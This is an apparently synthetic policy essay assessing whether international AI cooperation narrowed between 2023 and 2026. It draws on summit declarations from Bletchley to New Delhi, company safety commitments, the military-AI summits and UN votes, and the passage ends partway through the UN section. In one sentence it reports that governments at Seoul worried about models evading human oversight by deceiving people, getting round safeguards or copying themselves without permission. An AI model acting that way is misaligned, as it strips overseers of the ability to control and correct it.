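# Evidence from 2023 to 2026 on whether international AI cooperation is narrowing

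## What it would mean for AI cooperation to be narrowing

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) covers the declarations, shared standards, joint research, common institutions and direct talks through which governments try to handle the technology together. Governments have done a good deal of each since November 2023, when they signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Over the same years they have restricted one another's access to advanced chips and founded rival organisations. Diplomats and researchers disagree about whether a serious agreement on AI is becoming less likely, partly because they measure different things.

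### Who builds frontier AI, and why its risks cross borders

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Epoch AI, a research group, scores models on a common scale of capability. In its data, which run to about the end of 2025, every model to hold the top score since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, while o3, which the American company OpenAI had released that April, scored 146.8. The American companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also compete near the top, as do the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Companies elsewhere are further behind. A May 2025 model from France's Mistral AI scored 134.9.

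The race looks closer by other measures. According to *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford HAI's summary of its yearly survey of the field, the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. That does not contradict Epoch AI, since a small difference in score can take months to close. The same survey counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, with industry producing more than 90% of all notable models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Forecasts were still mixed in late November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at nine months and pointed to export controls, which are government rules that ban or require licenses for the sale of chips, equipment, computing access or models to other countries. Gul (2026), in *Why China's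 AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasted three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs.

This concentration helps anyone who wants an agreement, up to a point, because two governments have legal authority over nearly all the developers that matter. A treaty among the other 191 members of the United Nations would barely affect frontier AI development. But private companies hold the technology, so either government can keep a promise only to the extent that it controls its own industry.

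The other 191 countries still have a stake, because a model that helps someone write malicious software or design a pathogen can do damage far from the country where a company trained it. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and no government can recall the copies that people have downloaded. Competition also spreads risk, because governments know that slowing their own developers for safety may hand the lead to a rival. In the Bletchley declaration, governments called many of AI's risks "inherently international in nature".

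International cooperation on AI began before 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019, and 47 jurisdictions had endorsed it by the time of the update described in the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. China is not one of them, but it belongs to the G20 group of large economies, whose leaders endorsed AI principles that drew on the OECD's in June 2019 (OECD, 2024). On 25 November 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* names Britain and China among them; the United States was not a member at the time. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, opened its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and agreed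 on eleven guiding principles that October, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). It also agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers, which the European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) calls voluntary. The OECD and UNESCO texts are also non-binding.

### Less cooperation now, or less chance of agreement later

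"AI cooperation is narrowing" can mean that governments now do less together, or ask less of one another, than they did before. It can also mean that a meaningful future agreement is becoming less likely. "Meaningful" has no official definition, but a reasonable minimum is that the agreement changes what frontier AI developers may do and that outsiders can tell whether it has. A *window for cooperation* is a period in which such an agreement is more likely than it will be later.

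There is decent evidence that cooperation on AI's dangers has shrunk. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity as a pivot away from risks and towards an almost exclusive focus on benefits, and traced the same change through other international forums. It attributed the change to the Trump administration's influence, geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's record of success. Whether the decline lasts depends on which of these causes matters most, since an election can remove an administration but industry pressure may well grow as the industry does. We can't tell from the statement alone whether the decline is temporary or the start of a longer one.

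The current state of relations between countries can also be a poor guide to their prospects for cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in October 1962, but by the following August they had agreed on a hotline between their capitals and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

Diplomatic activity can also increase while the prospects for cooperation get worse. Within about six weeks in summer 2026, AI executives joined G7 leaders at Évian, and the United Nations brought all 193 member states together in Geneva to discuss AI governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) treats these meetings as evidence that the two countries are moving further apart.

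Some predictions about AI cooperation depend little on its current state. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a 2026 essay from a student-run outlet at the University of California San Diego, starts from a modest accord between Washington and Beijing but still concludes that the window is closing. It draws an analogy with trade, where it says a decade of tariffs and export controls failed to discipline American firms in China because their commercial ties were too entrenched. Frontier AI still involves only about two dozen labs across both countries, and the institutions that govern them are young enough to shape, but the essay expects growing commercial networks to eventually put AI beyond control too. The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that those networks will grow. Export controls push the two industries apart, and if they continue to do so, the window may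 never close in the way the essay predicts.

Present cooperation still matters for later agreements. They are easier to negotiate when officials have met before, both sides accept a shared vocabulary and a working channel exists, and harder when these are lost. But judging the chances of a later agreement from a decline in cooperation today also requires knowing why cooperation fell and whether that cause will last.

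### Five measures of cooperation

The word "cooperation" is too loose to count, so it helps to break it into parts that can move separately.

*Breadth* is how many states take part in an arrangement, and whether both the United States and China do. *US and Chinese participation* also needs its own measure, because an arrangement can include many states but not both of these. In 2021, 193 states backed UNESCO's recommendation, but the United States was not one of them. The G7's code included the United States but not China.

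*Depth* is how much an arrangement requires of its members, from shared principles at the shallow end to checkable duties at the deep end. Everything governments agreed before November 2023 is near the shallow end. The OECD presents this as an advantage because each country can adapt non-binding principles at its own pace. The lack of demanding requirements is probably also one reason so many countries could sign.

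*Standing machinery* means the bodies and channels that continue between meetings, such as a secretariat, a scientific panel or a direct line between governments. A body with staff and a budget can still act if something goes wrong a year after a summit ends.

*Compliance* is whether members do what they agreed to do, and whether anyone can find out. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rates the compliance mechanisms of existing arrangements as sufficient, insufficient or nonexistent. Compliance takes the longest of the five to assess, because members have had little time to breach a duty that took effect last month.

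The measures can move in opposite directions in the same year. A second essay, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, distinguishes U.S.–China policy cooperation, which broke down under the second Trump administration, from research cooperation, which intensified over the same period. Tracking only one of them would miss the opposite trend in the other.

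An arrangement's purpose matters as much as its size. In *Strategic Cooperation on AI* (March 2026), the American research organisation RAND distinguishes several functions: research, standard-setting, and monitoring and verification. Joint research produces knowledge that both sides can use, for example on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Standard-setting turns that knowledge into common tests and thresholds, and monitoring and verification check whether developers and governments keep to them. Each function demands much more of participants than the one before. Two laboratories can write a paper together without letting each other inside, but an inspector may need to see inside a data centre that its owner regards as a national secret. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new international bodies, lists seven models, including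 emergency response and the distribution of AI's benefits, neither of which fits neatly into any of RAND's functions.

Most of the theoretical argument is about verification. A game-theory report from RAND treats the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most tasks) as a choice that each side makes between accelerating and holding back, weighing the advantage of arriving first against the dangers of the technology. The incentives favour racing until the rivals can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each recognises the danger and knows that the other does too. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude more hopefully that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust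 each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for one side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not need trust. Whether such brakes can work in practice depends on the depth of the agreement and compliance with it, not on the number of signatories.

### A worked example with invented numbers

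Suppose that in each year there is some chance of a meaningful agreement, provided that none has come before. The chance of getting one within four years is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄),

where p₁ is the chance in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second, and so on. All the figures below are made up, and nobody has estimated the real ones this way. In the steady case the yearly chance stays at 10%. In the closing case it starts at 10% and halves each year. In the shock case it sits at 2% until a serious incident at the start of the third year lifts it to 20%.

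| Year | Steady: chance that year | Steady: total so far | Closing: chance that year | Closing: total so far | Shock: chance that year | Shock: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 5% | 15% | 2% | 4% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 2.5% | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| 4 | 10% | 34% | 1.25% | 18% | 20% | 39% |

After four years, the cumulative chance is about 34% in the steady case and about 18% in the closing case, and the gap keeps growing. At a steady 10% a year, the cumulative chance reaches 65% after ten years, while in the closing case it never exceeds about 19%. The steady case has no window in the sense defined above, because the chance is the same every year. In the closing case the window is open now but closing, and in the shock case it lies ahead. If the shock never comes, the cumulative chance after four years is only about 8%.

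The probability of no agreement in the first year was 90% in the steady case, 90% in the closing case and 98% in the shock case. An observer who initially gave each case a probability of 33% should therefore move only to 32%, 32% and 35% after a first year without an agreement. That year doesn't help distinguish the steady case from the closing case, because the outcome was equally likely in both. After four such years, the probabilities are still only 31%, 39% and 29%, if the shock arrives on schedule. A run of years without a treaty is weak evidence that a treaty is getting less likely, although it is the fact that people cite most readily. Better evidence has to come from the factors that would raise or lower the yearly chance of a treaty, and the five measures are a way to track them.

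### Four readings of the record

People who follow AI diplomacy read the events since Bletchley in four main ways.

- The window is closing, and terms that Washington and Beijing could still agree today will be out of reach in a few years.
- The window remains open, because both powers still have reason to want restraint and because, as Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues, talk of a race hides a distributed system of governance that is already emerging.
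- The window has not yet opened and needs a crisis to open it, the view of Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House.
- Broad rules are receding while narrow deals become easier, a reading that draws support from GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, which finds American, Chinese, European and Emirati rules converging on tests for a few extreme dangers.

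These readings predict different patterns. If the window is closing, US and Chinese participation should fall, and channels that lapse should not resume. If it remains open, recoveries should follow setbacks, and new arrangements should replace those that governments abandon. If deeper cooperation awaits a crisis, agreements should stay shallow year after year, however many states sign them, and then deepen suddenly after an incident. If narrow deals are getting easier, wide agreements should lose members or content while small ones, perhaps between just two governments, gain duties that someone can check. A single score for "cooperation" would miss this last pattern altogether.

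## Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four general summits on AI since November 2023, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each ended with a legally non-binding text for governments to sign. These texts are useful evidence mainly because successive hosts put similar documents to an overlapping group of states over 27 months, so readers can compare which governments signed each one and which subjects were dropped.

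A signature on such a text shows what a government wants to be seen supporting. It is poor evidence of what the government will do, because signing demands almost nothing of it and nobody checks afterwards. A refusal is usually more informative. A government that stays out of a non-binding text accepts some bad headlines, so it must either object to something in the document or want to be seen objecting.

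### Bletchley: a warning that both powers signed

Britain limited the first summit to 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. On the opening day, 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as a world first. The countries listed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) include the United States and China, along with India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

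The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people deliberately misuse them or because developers fail to keep them under control. It expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said frontier AI could also make disinformation worse.

The commitments in the Bletchley Declaration were much weaker than its warning about AI risks. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to develop safety policies at home, while accepting that these policies might differ by country. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in the declaration. It set up no secretariat and assigned nobody to report on progress.

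A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament described two British initiatives outside the declaration. One was a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The other was a new AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

China signed the declaration, but a smaller group met on the second day to discuss how governments and developers could test models together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company is on the list. Within a day of the declaration, the practical work on safety had gone to a group of American allies and partners.

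### Seoul: more detail, without China

The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the full set of texts. In an annex, the leaders stated a "shared ambition" to form an international network for the science of AI safety, which Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported as an agreement to launch a network of safety institutes.

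A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Accounts that list only 11 signatories for Seoul, such as CSIS's, cover only the leaders' text. The ministers' list is close to Bletchley's, but without Brazil, China and Ireland and with the addition of Mexico and New Zealand.

The ministers described the dangers in more detail than the signatories of any other summit text. They described models that could help terrorists or other non-state groups develop, produce or use chemical and biological weapons, and models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission. Most usefully, they planned to work out thresholds, levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They called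 this an "ambition", but it is the closest any of the governments came to a promise with a deadline.

China signed neither Seoul text, one of which is the most detailed of all the summit texts. China's absence is too simple an explanation for that detail, because the eleven had been working as a group since Bletchley and the agenda on testing was theirs.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

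Companies made the firmest promises at the Seoul summit, and the leaders acknowledged them in a single clause. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit explaining when it would consider a model's risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that point. If it could not, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. The original sixteen included the Beijing developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), although the Chinese government signed nothing in Seoul.

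CSIS reported in early 2025 that many of the companies that had committed to publishing frameworks had done so, although none presented its framework at the Paris summit, where they preferred to show off new products. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, later counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve were among the 20 that had made the commitments, so about 60% of those companies had met the requirement to publish.

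The promise not to build or release a dangerous model is much harder to assess. Each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. A company can therefore satisfy the commitment by setting a lenient threshold, and outsiders would struggle to notice. No body has the authority to settle disputes about whether a company has kept its promise, either. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without publishing details of its safety tests at the time. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

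These commitments nonetheless changed what developers do more than the governments' own texts did. Several companies wrote policies they had not had before, and critics could then hold them to those policies. The deadline probably helped.

### Paris: two governments refuse

France hosted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries at its February 2025 summit and, CSIS wrote, tried to replace the language of risk with optimism, investment and adoption. President Emmanuel Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI. The larger guest list made agreement harder to reach, in CSIS's view, but it suited France's search for investors.

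Counts of the signatories differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported 60 countries, and CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has 73 entries because it includes organisations such as UNESCO and the software company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. The Canadian list is the best source for which governments signed.

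The text's priorities are wider access to AI, openness and trust, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international coordination. The word "risks" occurs once, in a sentence about information integrity, compared with well over a dozen times in the Bletchley declaration. The one short paragraph on safety mostly praises the two earlier summits. The text does not mention the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then.

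At the Paris summit, nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, founded a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. The signatories also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and reaffirmed their support for two United Nations projects: a scientific panel and a global dialogue. On paper, these were more initiatives than Bletchley had created, but almost none of them concerned dangerous models.

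Neither the United States nor Britain signed. The Law Gazette noted that the US government never published its reasons, so they have to be inferred from reporting and from officials' remarks at the summit. CSIS wrote that the administration reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to PYMNTS, a source close to the summit told reporters that the organisers had expected the refusal because the US resisted strict regulation.

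The vice president's speech on 11 February gives the best public account of what the administration wanted instead. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about opportunity. He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
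- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
- The administration would favour growth in AI that creates jobs.

Vance aimed much of the rest of his speech at Europe. He complained about the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and about what its privacy law, the GDPR, costs small firms. He warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. CSIS reported that he also ruled out partnership with authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship and surveillance, which its analyst took as a hint at China. He left before the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke. *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) described a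 widening three-way rift over the technology.

However, Vance did say that building trust would need "international regulatory regimes", provided they encouraged AI rather than strangled it. He objected to the kind of rules that other governments, particularly European ones, had in mind.

The British government gave almost the opposite explanation. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address harder questions about national security. Downing Street said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Officials denied that they were following Washington. A British government source cited by PYMNTS also had concerns about specific language that Britain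 had been unable to change.

Five months later, in a letter of 24 July answering a question from a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the points about governance and national security. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. This suggests that Britain's reasons for refusing differed from Washington's, because a government that objected to the environmental passages, as Washington reportedly did, would have had little reason to sign a text on sustainability.

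The US government apparently thought the declaration went too far towards global governance, while the British government thought it did not go far enough. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the British government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. The public evidence is not enough to establish whether a wish to stay close to the US influenced Britain's decision.

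China signed the Paris declaration and the United States did not, the reverse of what happened in Seoul. China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, told the summit that his country was willing to work with others on AI security. But whether a country signed is a poor guide to its conduct. China gave up nothing by signing, since the text set no limits on its developers and imposed no reporting duties. Although Britain refused to sign, it kept running its safety institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute within days of the summit, and it continued to support the International AI Safety Report.

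### New Delhi: everyone signs

India's summit in February 2026 was larger again, with 300,000 people attending according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Its declaration had the most signatories so far, including China, Russia, and the two governments that had refused to sign in Paris, the United States and Britain. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran and Israel, although the governments in each pair were at war or openly hostile to each other.

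Published totals range from 88 to 91, depending on the date. When India released the text on 21 February, its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the endorsements at 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists the 89 endorsers after Bangladesh joined but before the other two did. They are 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The final total is thus 89 countries and two organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*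 (2026) lists the same 89 countries but mentions only the EU alongside them.

The list of signatories grew in New Delhi, but it no longer includes South Africa and Nigeria, which had both signed in Paris. They are missing even though India had promoted the event as the first of these summits in the Global South.

The declaration is about spreading AI's benefits. Its seven themes are skills, access for disadvantaged groups, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources and economic growth. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. In the closest passage, on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", the signatories recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. They did not mention biological weapons, loss of control or frontier models.

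The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi Declaration. The signatories mostly "take note" of work that others had prepared, such as a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of successful uses of AI and a "Trusted AI Commons" of tools and tests. Taking note of a project does not commit a government to fund it, join it or use it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

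Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office and led the US delegation, told the other governments at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He criticised the planned UN Global Dialogue for maintaining an "atmosphere of fear" and argued that a focus on speculative risks would entrench large companies and shut out poorer countries. He offered American technology, with financing, technical volunteers and a programme for bringing partner countries' own AI companies into the American supply chain. A year earlier, Vance had still spoken of international regimes that the United States might like. Kratsios did not suggest that any would be acceptable, but the United States endorsed the summit's declaration that same week.

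Brookings suggested that the endorsement "might reveal some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation", even though the administration opposes binding rules and new governing bodies. That reading is fair, but the declaration had also changed to suit Washington. It dropped the Paris passages on diversity, inclusivity and UN processes, and added a reference to respecting national sovereignty. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, noted that the wording on industry-led measures matched the administration's own positions. The United States could sign without giving up any of its reported objections.

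Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text is harder to explain. It refused to sign in Paris, saying it wanted more clarity on global governance and a more serious treatment of national security. The New Delhi text is less clear on governance and says nothing substantial about national security, so by the same standard Britain should have refused again. Perhaps it had other reasons for refusing in Paris, or perhaps ministers saw no point in another public row over a document that committed them to so little.

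China endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though, according to TIME, it was "all but absent" from the summit, which was held in the week of Chinese New Year and hosted by a strategic rival. The United States endorsed the text too, but that doesn't mean American and Chinese officials negotiated anything with each other.

Companies also made new promises in New Delhi, called "frontier AI commitments", which were mainly about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. TIME noted that these commitments did not overtly mention what earlier summits had tried to do. Nobody appears to have asked the Seoul signatories to account for their frameworks.

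The summits will continue, although in early 2025 some European officials told CSIS they were thinking of asking for them to stop because Paris had produced so little. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the fifth summit for 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo centre in Geneva. Switzerland's two priorities are using AI for prosperity and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe, which puts the word "safe" back on the official agenda. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

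### Did more signatures mean weaker texts?

The table compares the texts, with separate rows for the two that governments signed in Seoul. "Catastrophic risk named" covers any mention of catastrophic harm or of dangers on that scale, such as help with biological weapons. A text gets a "yes" for a follow-up body if its signatories founded, or agreed to found, a body that would keep working between summits. A commitment is checkable if an outsider could later judge whether a government kept it.

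| Text | Countries | Outside the EU | US signed | China signed | Catastrophic risk named | Follow-up body created | Checkable commitment made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 | 7 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | 22 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | 31 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
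| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 | 62 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Some of these answers are close calls. The Seoul leaders only stated an ambition to form their network, and India's voluntary platforms could count as follow-up bodies on a generous reading. The ministers' plan for thresholds is close to a "yes" in the last column, but it was also only an ambition, so a government could not break it.

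The number of countries signing rose from 28 at Bletchley to 89 in New Delhi. Part of this increase comes from more EU members signing individually. Only six did so at Bletchley, where the EU also signed as a bloc, while all 27 did in Paris and New Delhi. Outside the EU, the number rose from 22 at Bletchley to 31 in Paris and 62 in New Delhi, so most of the real widening came in New Delhi. Hosts also invited more countries each time, and a government that did not sign at Bletchley may not have been invited.

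The declarations gained depth between Bletchley and the ministers' meeting in Seoul, with almost the same number of countries, then became shallower in Paris and again in New Delhi. Their depth was always limited, and neither the first nor the last contained checkable duties. Over the series, governments lost a shared description of the danger and the beginnings of a plan to define when a model is too dangerous.

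That loss matters for a later agreement because two governments can't negotiate limits on models that help people make biological weapons until both accept that such models are a problem. The United States and China endorsed roughly that idea when they signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and neither has withdrawn its signature. But a government that wants to revive the idea can no longer cite the latest summit text.

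The larger number of governments may explain the weaker language on safety, since 89 governments will agree on less than 28 will. American pressure fits the timing equally well. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and its officials disliked the whole subject of AI safety. Yet the United States didn't sign the Paris text, which was already weak on safety. American pressure may still have shaped the drafting, but France had its own reasons to prefer talk of investment, and so did India a year later. Poorer countries also had good reason to care more about access to AI than about the behaviour of models that a handful of foreign companies were building. Five texts are too few to separate these causes.

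American and Chinese participation has not declined steadily. Both countries signed in 2023, only one signed in each of the next two years, and both signed again in 2026. If the window for cooperation is closing, that return needs an explanation. The simplest is that the New Delhi declaration required nothing of its signatories, which fits better with the view that broad agreements survive by losing their content. That view also holds that narrower deals are getting easier, but the summits alone cannot show this.

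### The military summits went the other way

The four declarations do not cover military uses of AI. A note on the Paris statement limited it to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Governments have discussed military AI at a separate series of meetings called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The texts from those meetings are also non-binding, which makes them a useful comparison.

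| Summit | Endorsing states | US endorsed | China endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

In The Hague, governments issued a short "call to action" on the responsible use of military AI. In Seoul, they agreed on a more detailed "blueprint for action", which China did not endorse, though it sent a representative. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 states present in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed 20 principles. These covered human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35.

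On the military side, fewer countries signed over time, and the United States and China both dropped out, one after the other. The A Coruña meeting took place about two weeks before the New Delhi summit, under the same American and Chinese governments. Both countries refused the military text but accepted the civil one, which rules out a general unwillingness to sign anything about AI. The difference probably lies in the content of the documents. Principles on weapons and chains of command affect systems that the two armed forces are building, even when nobody can enforce them, while New Delhi's charter and playbooks did not require either government to change what it was doing.

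## Votes and new bodies at the United Nations

Each of the 193 members of the United Nations has one vote in its General Assembly, so no other forum gives a wider count of governments' positions on AI. Most Assembly resolutions only make recommendations to member states, although the Assembly can also set up UN bodies and appoint people to them. Many resolutions pass "without a vote" (diplomats also call this consensus), which means only that no member asked for one. A government that dislikes a text can stay silent, and the record will still show that the Assembly agreed. If a member requests a recorded vote, the UN publishes how each country voted.

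From March 2024 to August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its four main texts on civilian AI without a vote. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the UN's new scientific panel and lost by 117 to 2.

### Four months of mutual support in 2024

On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first devoted to AI. The United States led the drafting of the text, which concerned "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. On 1 July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on capacity-building, the UN's term for the training, equipment and institutions that let a country use and govern a technology for itself. China led that resolution, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States.

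The United States and China had therefore each co-sponsored the other's resolution within about four months. This committed them to little, because both resolutions were non-binding, left out military uses and dealt far more with development than with rules for companies training frontier models. The Chinese text also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which clearly bears on American chip controls, but the United States kept those controls after co-sponsoring it.

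That September, world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad plan for reforming international cooperation, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. Russia tried to add a late amendment against interference in countries' domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. In the Compact, governments agreed to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*), but left the details for later.

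### Agreement in August 2025, rejection in September

The hardest question in the talks that followed was how much influence governments should have over the scientists. According to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its members. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such influence. They largely prevailed, although member states can nominate candidates and the Assembly appoints the members.

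The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Denmark, speaking for the European Union, called the consensus a strong signal that the UN remained relevant. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but warned others not to think it had given up its priorities, above all capacity-building.

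At the same meeting, the American delegate requested a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. American diplomats were therefore willing to oppose a resolution alone that morning, but they did not request a vote on the AI resolution. Washington may have thought the new bodies too weak to be worth opposing, or may not have settled its position yet.

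On 24 September 2025, the White House's Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" and global governance of AI. He repeated the message in New Delhi five months later. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already opposed letting international bodies write AI governance frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

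American officials object most consistently to a general authority over AI and have been more open to work on particular dangers. The day before Kratsios spoke, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. In June 2026, a State Department official who opposed global AI standards still saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov. This fits the view that narrow deals remain possible while broad rules become less likely.

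### What a vote of 117 to 2 shows and hides

In February 2026 the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members from a list recommended by Secretary-General António Guterres. The United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

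The United States and Paraguay voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

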